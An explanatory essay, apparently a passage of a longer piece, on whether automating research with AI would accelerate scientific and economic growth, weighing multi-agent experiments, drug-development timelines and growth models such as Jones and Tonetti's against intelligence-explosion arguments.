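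Computing power doesn't remove the limit in AI research either. Researchers can't try every possible model and keep the best, because a model with ten trillion internal numbers, each only a 0 or a 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, more than the visible universe has room to store. Training a model also includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let researchers train more models at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each run shorter.

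Copies of the same model are also likely to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who argued with Einstein about the theory for decades. Einstein disliked the idea that nature is fundamentally random, and ninety-nine colleagues who shared that dislike wouldn't have changed his mind.

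Deutsch would surely agree with Trammell that a second copy doing the same research is almost worthless, that differences between minds are valuable, and that some steps have to wait for others. But Trammell expects the sameness of AIs to be temporary. He thinks artificial networks are much easier to reshape than brains, so developers should eventually be able to make a team of AIs more varied than any human team. He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. These advantages could greatly raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but the increase would happen only once.

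What happens after that jump matters most if AI improves AI, because better software would then let the same chips run ever more researchers. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the technology for dividing up research improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that researchers are trying to improve, progress still keeps accelerating, but more slowly than those models predict.
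- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case is right, but Trammell proposes an experiment to help find out. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. They could see at what group size agents began to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raised that size. The fixed time matters because, in a longer project, progress also slows as the easy improvements run out.

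### How results change with the number of agents

Several teams have run experiments that resemble parts of Trammell's proposal. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) entered agents in 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild large pieces of software from scratch without internet access. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) had agents look for gaps in existing research.

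| Experiment | Measure | Score by number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Percentile among human competitors after 24 hours | 1 agent: 56.8; 4: 71.2; 8: 71.8 |
| Zhan and colleagues, five programs | Percentage of tests passed | 1 agent: 19.3; 8: 20.7; 32: 26.5; 128: 28.8 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc only | Percentage of tests passed | 1 agent: 33.9; 128: 50.9; 1,024: 55.1 |
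| *AI-Supervisor* | Average rating of the gaps found | 1 agent: 2.97; 3: 3.39; 5: 3.23; 7: 3.19 |

More agents usually helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, a thousand times as many agents passed about 1.6 times as many tests. Test scores are a poor measure of the pace of progress, since the last tests are usually the hardest and scores can't exceed 100 per cent.

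The time a group takes to reach a given score is closer to what λ measures. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the half-hour check, while 8 agents first did so at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took about a third of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4. If λ were 0.75, they would have been eight times as fast. This is one task with widely spaced checks, so the true figure could be quite different, but I expect rebuilding a known program to be easier to divide than most research.

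Sharing solutions seems to matter more than the number of agents alone. In the Kaggle experiment, agents normally built on the best solutions any of them had found. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues made eight agents work separately, the best result reached the 65th percentile after 72 hours, compared with 63.5 for a single agent and 76 for eight agents that shared their solutions.

The same experiment gives some evidence against Deutsch's view that thinking in series is better. Each agent had its own graphics chip, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues could compare groups using the same total chip time. After 144 chip-hours (six days for one agent, 18 hours for eight), a group of eight copies of the same model was 7.5 percentile points ahead of the single agent. The single agent tended to get stuck improving one approach, while the group kept several going.

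Identical copies can also come to specialise. Zhan and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions apart from an identification number, and put no agent in charge. With 128 agents, some began choosing reviewers for their relevant experience. With 1,024, several specialised in combining other agents' work. An agent with finished code would contact a few of these specialists and give the code to the first that was free. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that clones must all compete for the same job, although dividing up work on a program is easier than having different ideas.

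Trammell's worry about shared blind spots also has some support. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. The result slightly outperformed the version released by the model's maker. But the agents mostly recombined known methods, settled early on one approach, and rarely checked whether their training data was correct. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached milestones sooner than one, but at about three times the cost, partly because they repeated each other's work.

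OpenAI took steps to avoid this in its work on Navier–Stokes. It asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used another AI system to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. Nearly 100 agents had solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, which made Navier–Stokes look promising, so OpenAI's staff moved agents to it from other problems. People were still supplying some of the parallelisation technology.

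*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closest to the problem Trammell suggests. It set agents to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute experiments, and compared a single agent with three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its internal numbers. The teams' seven improvements were spread across many parts of the training program, which suggests that dividing the work helped them search more widely. But comparing one agent with three teams can't show where the ceiling is. That would take the same test with hundreds or thousands of agents, and enough chips to run all their experiments.

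## Is a shortage of intelligence what holds progress back?

A million extra researchers are worth having only if a shortage of researchers is holding progress back. Deutsch's remark that most human creativity goes to waste is some evidence against a shortage, since people don't usually waste what they are short of. It is not conclusive, because scarce resources are sometimes wasted too. During a drought, a city can lose a quarter of its water through leaking pipes, and either repairs or rain would help. A better test is whether output rises when more talent is put to use, and economists have looked for this in several ways.

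### Lost Einsteins

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records from 1996 to 2014 with tax returns to trace 1.2 million inventors back to their families. Children of the richest 1 per cent were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. White children were more than three times as likely as black children, and 82 per cent of 40-year-old inventors were men.

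Ability explains only part of this. Among New York schoolchildren, maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor, and almost none of the gap between men and women. Scores five years later accounted for half the gap between rich and poor, so poorer children seem to fall behind during their school years.

Growing up near inventors matters too. Among people living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, where many medical device makers are based, were especially likely to patent in that field. Children whose parents held patents in amplifiers were much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas, a difference that genes are unlikely to explain. Girls followed the example of local women inventors but not of local men.

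Bell and colleagues estimate that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the idea production function, four times the research effort would make progress about 2.8 times as fast at first (4^0.75), and technology would end up about 54 per cent more advanced. This calculation assumes that the new inventors would be as good as existing ones. There is some evidence for that, since other researchers cite patents by inventors from under-represented groups about as often as anyone else's. The calculation also ignores the work those people would give up to become inventors.

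Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than contestants with the same score from rich countries, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Closing the gap between countries would raise the whole group's publications by about 10 per cent and its citations by 17 per cent. That gain is modest, but it covers only teenagers who had already found a teacher and a place in a national team, and leaves out those who never heard of the competition. The study measures only mathematics, however, so a contestant who became a surgeon counts as a loss.

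The largest estimate is for the whole American economy. White men made up 94 per cent of doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, the future Supreme Court judge, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 but could only get a job as a legal secretary. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) assume that the innate talent of women and black men, compared with that of white men, stayed the same over those fifty years. They then infer changes in barriers and preferences from changes in these groups' jobs and wages. Depending on the version of the model, better use of talent explains 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in market output per person. In the main version, better access to education and training contributed far more than a decline in discrimination by employers.

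Some of that growth came from women moving from unpaid work at home, which market output doesn't count, into paid jobs. The gain was also one-off, since a profession can stop turning women away only once. And most doctors and lawyers don't invent anything, so the result reflects the value of talent in general more than its value in research.

All this supports Deutsch's claim about waste, but not the conclusion that extra minds would add little. The lost Einsteins lacked a good school, an inventor next door or an employer willing to hire them. An AI model gets much of the equivalent from training, and its owner can put it to work on research straight away. Helping people become inventors is worth doing anyway, but it is slow. Inventors tend to get their most important patents in their mid-forties, so a ten-year-old who meets an engineer in 2026 might do her best work around 2060.

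These studies don't show what would happen if the number of minds grew enormously while everything else stayed the same. As America gained doctors and lawyers, it also built hospitals and law firms for them to work in. If we added a million AI biologists without building more laboratories, the shortage of laboratories would soon limit their work.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, proposes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with the returns to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could be the equivalent of planes:

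- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow quickly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days.
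- Human constraints, such as laws, habits and governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- The laws of physics, which limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

He still expects AI to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that perhaps more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool or technique. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill, and many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

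CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that could have come sooner, although hindsight makes any discovery look overdue. Repeated success by the same scientists is weaker evidence that intelligence is the limit, because a great discovery also brings a scientist more money and better students for the next one. Amodei also notes that a lack of support from other scientists often delays discoveries for years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. This may count against his argument, since it looks more like a shortage of people willing to fund unfashionable ideas than a shortage of intelligence.

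The forecast period starts only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He uses the same definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. At the end of 2026, AI meets parts of it, at least in mathematics, but nobody has shown that a model can outdo the best biologists at biology as a whole. So it is too early to judge the forecast. If it is right, the first sign should be many new laboratory tools, perhaps ten a year as important as gene editing, well before most of the cures.

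### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect transformation to take decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool, that people can stay in control of it, and that it will spread at the pace of earlier tools. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

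*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, innovation (the development of products that use them), and adoption. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and adoption requires law firms to start using the tool. Each stage has its own speed limit, so better models don't automatically change how lawyers work.

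In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic's experience shows that a hospital can adopt AI enthusiastically without replacing people, so it doesn't support the claim that adoption has to be slow.

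Another limit is that much useful knowledge isn't written down, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's car factories because blueprints couldn't show them how the shop floor worked. An AI could learn a lot by watching through cameras, but Frey points out that workers would have to cooperate and European privacy law would be an obstacle.

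Critics think the comparison with earlier tools understates how much AI could change. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true even if the change took fifty years.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They complain that people who correctly identify a bottleneck often stop there. Someone who says that clinical trials are the slow part of medicine should also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing some testing on computers.

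This view is closer to Amodei's than it first appears. Both sides expect other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, and both think people can loosen some of those limits. They disagree mostly about how long that will take, which probably varies by product. A hospital run largely by AI would have to change nearly everyone's job, but doctors can prescribe an AI-designed pill without changing how they work. Amodei notes that new medicines usually do get used once they exist.

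### A new drug, from target to approval

Suppose biologists suspect that a protein causes a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on this protein, called the target. They improve the molecule through many rounds of design and testing, then check its safety in animals. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in patients, and Phase III trials test whether it works in a much larger group. Regulators then review the results.

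Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated typical times for these steps in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The table combines their estimates with a rough guess that thinking makes up half of the design work and of the approval process, and a fifth of the testing in animals and people.

| Step | Years | Years of thinking (guess) | Years left if thinking were instant |
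|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn it into a promising candidate | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Improve the candidate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

If thinking were instant, getting a drug from target to approval would take a third less time. The rest of the time is spent making compounds, growing cells, finding patients and waiting to see what happens to them. Different guesses would change the total, but not by enough to bring it down to a year or two.

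Nine years per drug would be a serious problem for Amodei's forecast, because a decade of AI biology would produce few finished medicines until its last year or so. He assumes a delay of about one year, citing the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which he says took nine months to approve and should have taken about two. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, so hardly any of that year was spent thinking. Companies and governments saved years mainly by overlapping the trial phases and making doses before they knew the results, which took money and urgency more than new ideas. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare.

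Better thinking could do more for drugs than faster thinking. By Paul and colleagues' estimates, the chances of getting through Phase I, Phase II, Phase III and approval are 54, 34, 70 and 91 per cent:

0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91 ≈ 0.12

Only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. Developers who are wrong about a disease usually find out in Phase II. If a better explanation of the disease doubled the Phase II success rate from 34 to 68 per cent, twice as many of the drugs entering trials would reach patients without any trial running faster, although companies would have to pay for more Phase III trials.

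### When more intelligence removes the other limits

Amodei expects intelligence to find more and more ways round the other limits over time. With clinical trials, one way is to invent drugs that work much better. He points out that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and that companies need huge trials to tell such a small benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb for trials that compare averages is:

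patients per group ≈ 16 × (normal variation between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

Suppose blood pressure typically varies between patients by 16 points. A trial of a drug that lowers it by 2 points needs about 1,024 patients in each group, while a trial of one that lowers it by 10 points needs about 41. Because the second drug works five times as well, its trial needs a twenty-fifth as many patients, and recruiting them is much quicker.

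A strong effect doesn't prove that a drug is safe, though. To be 95 per cent confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. If the harm takes five years to appear, they also have to wait that long.

Another way is to measure something that changes sooner. A drug to prevent dementia might need a ten-year trial, but a blood test that reliably predicted dementia could give the answer in months. But the quick measure can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. They had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives, because irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that they more than doubled the death rate.

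Thinking alone can be enough to make progress when the evidence already exists but nobody has put it together, as with CRISPR. Particle physicists, however, need measurements that no existing machine can make. An AI could design a better accelerator and perhaps speed up its construction, but someone would still have to build it.

Limits that people impose can change only if those people agree to change them. An AI might show that a shorter trial would have caught nearly all of the dangerous drugs of the past fifty years. Regulators and voters would still have to decide how many missed dangerous drugs they were willing to risk, and more intelligence doesn't settle that.

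Finding a way round a limit can take as long as the wait it is meant to avoid. For example, researchers can't know that a blood test predicts dementia until they have followed people long enough to see who develops it. If no suitable records exist and the follow-up takes ten years, the test can't help patients during that decade, however many AIs work on the problem, but every dementia trial afterwards could be years shorter.

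## How far would automated thinking raise economic growth?

In growth theory, machines could speed up economic growth without being cleverer than people, even though the world already has eight billion human minds. A country can use its savings to build more factories and computers but not to add more people, so the supply of human thought grows slowly however rich the country gets. If machines could do the same work as people, the country could spend part of its output on more machine workers, then spend part of what those workers produce on still more.

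### Workers that savings can buy

Suppose a machine that does an ordinary job costs $60,000 and earns its owner $20,000 a year after electricity and repairs. After three years, the owner can buy a second machine with the earnings. If the owner keeps reinvesting, the number of machines doubles every three years and reaches 1,024 after thirty years.

This works only if the thousandth machine earns as much as the first, and capital doesn't usually behave like that. In a typical growth model, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about 26 per cent (2^(1/3)). A farmer who buys a second tractor can still drive only one at a time. But if machines drive the tractors too, doubling the machines doubles output, at least until land or raw materials run short. Growth then depends only on saving:

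growth of output = share of output saved × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose an economy of machine workers saves 20 per cent of its output, has capital worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year. It would grow by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year, without new technology or more human workers. That is roughly America's long-run growth rate, including population growth, but America needs both to sustain it. If technology also improved until the same capital produced twice as much, the machine economy's growth would rise to 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 11 per cent, and further improvements would raise it again.

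*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of such models, describes automated production as capital that replicates itself and automated research as capital that improves itself. Either can happen without the other, and their effects differ.

Suppose machines do all the research while people still do most other work. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machine researchers, and they improve technology further. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the idea production function, a 10 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 15 per cent, because a richer economy also builds more capital. Spending 15 per cent more on research then improves technology by another 4.6 per cent, and the next round adds only 2.1 per cent. The gains keep shrinking, and the total comes to nearly twice the original improvement.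 Growth would accelerate without limit only if each round were larger than the one before.

The best-known paper on automating research is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that growth in their model accelerates rapidly only if machines take over invention completely. If people still have to do even a few essential steps, those steps limit the pace of invention.

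### Weak links

In Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of economic development, one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. He named the theory after the rubber seal that went stiff in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Economists now call an essential task a weak link if its slow improvement limits total output, however much the other tasks improve.

How much a weak link matters depends on how well other tasks can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Between zero and one, doing more of one task helps, but no amount of it can replace another. Above one, people could manage without any one task.

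If machines could do a group of tasks in unlimited quantities for nothing, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the tasks' current share of total costs. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s). Drug development follows the same arithmetic. If thinking takes a third of the time, making it instant gets the drug to patients 1.5 times as fast.

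| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans about 2 per cent richer if σ is one half. If thinking work costs a third of national income and σ is 0.3, automating all of it perfectly would raise that income by 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19 per cent gain from a more recent article by Charles Jones, but for automating half of all economic inputs, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

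The best evidence that σ is below one comes from computers. Chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough extra computing to raise that share.

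These gains are small partly because of the odd assumption that people whose work became free would then do nothing. Suppose instead that thinking workers receive half of all wages, and that they all move to the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. That is too high, since a tax lawyer can't quickly become a good plumber, but the true figure should be between the two. All of these figures are one-time rises in the level of output, and they leave out the discoveries that free automated thinking might produce.

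### Why growth has stayed at 2 per cent

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

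This history supports two views of past inventions. Electricity, engines and computers may have been unable to raise the growth rate, or they may have kept it from falling. In the second case, Jones suggests in a lecture, AI may be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2 per cent for a while longer, which he calls the pessimistic view. He also thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

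### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation contributed to past growth, then project that contribution forward. In their model, making anything requires a fixed list of tasks, and firms use a machine for a task once it becomes cheaper than a person. Government statistics cover output, wages and capital, but there is no record of what share of tasks machines did in 1957.

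ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, firms automated roughly 2 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved at the same rate. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, because when machines only get better at the tasks they already do, the slower-improving tasks left to people soon become weak links that limit output.

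The method is ingenious, but its results depend heavily on ChatGPT's guesses. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In their instructions for the car industry, they told the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the version for agriculture.

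### Slow growth, then an explosion

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In both, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, for research as well as for goods.

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Machines improve as they have in private business generally. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
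- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income means that growth accelerates so fast that the equations stop making sense. Land, energy or something else the model leaves out would limit growth well before then. The fast simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, which America didn't have, so it is safer to read it as showing an explosion about forty years after machines everywhere begin improving that quickly, rather than on a particular date. In newer simulations, which Jones presented in May 2026, the fast case reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040.

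Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ (phi). As long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above. Roughly:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people's work + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

With σ at 0.3, this gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1, for the historical pattern, and about 2 for the computer industry, where the automation rate is 4 per cent. Raising σ to 0.5 would raise the value for the historical pattern to 1.3. The cautious case is therefore very close to the boundary, and its result that growth stays slow over the next few decades is more robust than its result that growth never explodes.

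Long-run growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3 per cent do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If none do, growth explodes. But if automation follows its historical pattern, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from growth figures alone which one the economy is on.

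### When does automated research become explosive?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get much faster growth by modelling research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For example, better software makes chip designers more productive, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. They call this the technological feedback. Their model also includes an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

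Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The same kind of test applied to the shrinking rounds of 15, 4.6 and 2.1 per cent, but here an advance in one field can also lead to advances in several others. A field whose progress would die out on its own can still be part of explosive growth if advances in related fields keep making its researchers more productive.

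In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, machines take over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. The model still reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

The simulation is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence about when it would happen. Most of its speed comes from software, where researchers disagree about the returns to more research. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but that condition is a large part of what Jones and Tonetti dispute.

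### Can software improve itself on the same chips?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, so that each advance makes the next one come sooner. New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest version would rely on software alone. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours tests for this by asking whether algorithms at least double in quality when researchers double their effort and the number of chips stays the same.

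Suppose AI does all the research, and its software first doubles in efficiency in three months. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling research effort eventually produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, and λ is again 0.75, each doubling takes about 8 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into about three years. If doubling research effort eventually produces only 0.8 of a doubling, each doubling takes about 14 per cent longer than the last.

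For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values imply only about 0.3 of a doubling, so software would have to be a very unusual field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that it probably is. AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests a figure above 1. If so, an AI that could fully automate its own development might be followed within months by far more advanced ones, even on the same chips.

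This comparison is flawed because AI companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If those experiments drove much of the progress, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the past record suggests. With a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips, each could run only a hundredth as many experiments.

σ also matters within AI research, this time between thinking and computing power. If experiments make up half the cost and σ is one half, unlimited free thinking would only double the pace of research. If σ is above one, thinking could replace experiments, and there would be no such limit. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies. One version of their model gave about 2.6, while another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, gave roughly zero. Which estimate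 is closer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data don't settle that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies data as another possible bottleneck besides computing power, along with human labour if AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that for progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers must come to need less computing power as well as become more capable. If a more capable model needs ten times the computing power, a company with the same hardware can run only a tenth as many researchers. Halving the computing power each one needs doubles their number, which helps AI research in the way that population growth used to help human research.

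### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At 1.25 per cent a year, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. Under their version of the idea production function, achieving this in ten years would require research effort to grow about 2.2-fold every year, ending up roughly 2,700 times as large as at the start.

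They estimate that AI's research capacity is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies increase their computing power around 2.5-fold and a given ability gets about ten times cheaper to run. They call this more than 500 times as fast as the growth in human research. That figure compares yearly growth of 2,400% with 4%, which exaggerates the difference. Measured by doubling times (eleven weeks against nearly eighteen years), AI's capacity is growing about 80 times as fast.

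Either way, it is far more than 2.2-fold. Growth of 25-fold a year can't last for a decade, but once AI is doing about as much research as people, much slower growth would be enough. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on extrapolating the fastest trends.

This result depends on treating research effort as a single quantity that machines can supply. A sudden 250-fold increase in research effort, sustained for ten years, would also produce a century of progress. But if free thinking alone had to provide that increase, with σ at one half, then laboratories, materials, patients and other inputs besides thinking could make up no more than 0.4 per cent of the cost of research (1 ÷ 250). In medicine they make up far more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to expand industry, and their forecast depends on this, because automated thinking wouldn't be enough without many more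 places to test ideas.

### Are the economists extrapolating the wrong past?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that the Jones and Tonetti model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests several changes to the model, most of which would make it predict faster growth.

One change to the model would be to let inventors aim at weak links. As it stands, new ideas help with every task according to a fixed pattern, but a real weak link is expensive, so whoever automates it can make a fortune. This is a good criticism, though a large reward doesn't guarantee success. Families have paid a lot for childcare for decades, but nobody has built a machine that can look after a toddler.

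Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. That addresses the slow growth of human labour, but only for tasks that digital workers can do. If they can write software but not rewire a house, electricians remain a weak link however many digital workers there are. Since the model puts all ideas in one pool, it also can't represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves tractors, the process behind Davidson and colleagues' six years.

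Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says the dispute is mostly about robots. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Once machines can do every task that growth requires, people are no longer the weak link, however badly other tasks substitute for human labour. The weak link would then be something else, probably energy. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti think people may still be rewiring old buildings and comforting confused dementia patients for several decades.

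Their data can't settle this, because they end in 2023 at the latest. Recent progress in AI may be a real break in the trend, as Bayesian Investor thinks. But the computer industry shows that even very fast automation can leave essential work for people to do. A robot that works in a demonstration can also still be too expensive or unreliable for a building site.

| Where they differ | Slower growth | Faster growth |
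|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | About 0.3, according to Jones and Tonetti | Hardly matters once machines can do every essential task, according to Bayesian Investor |
| Speed of automation | 2 to 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Most remaining tasks within a few years |
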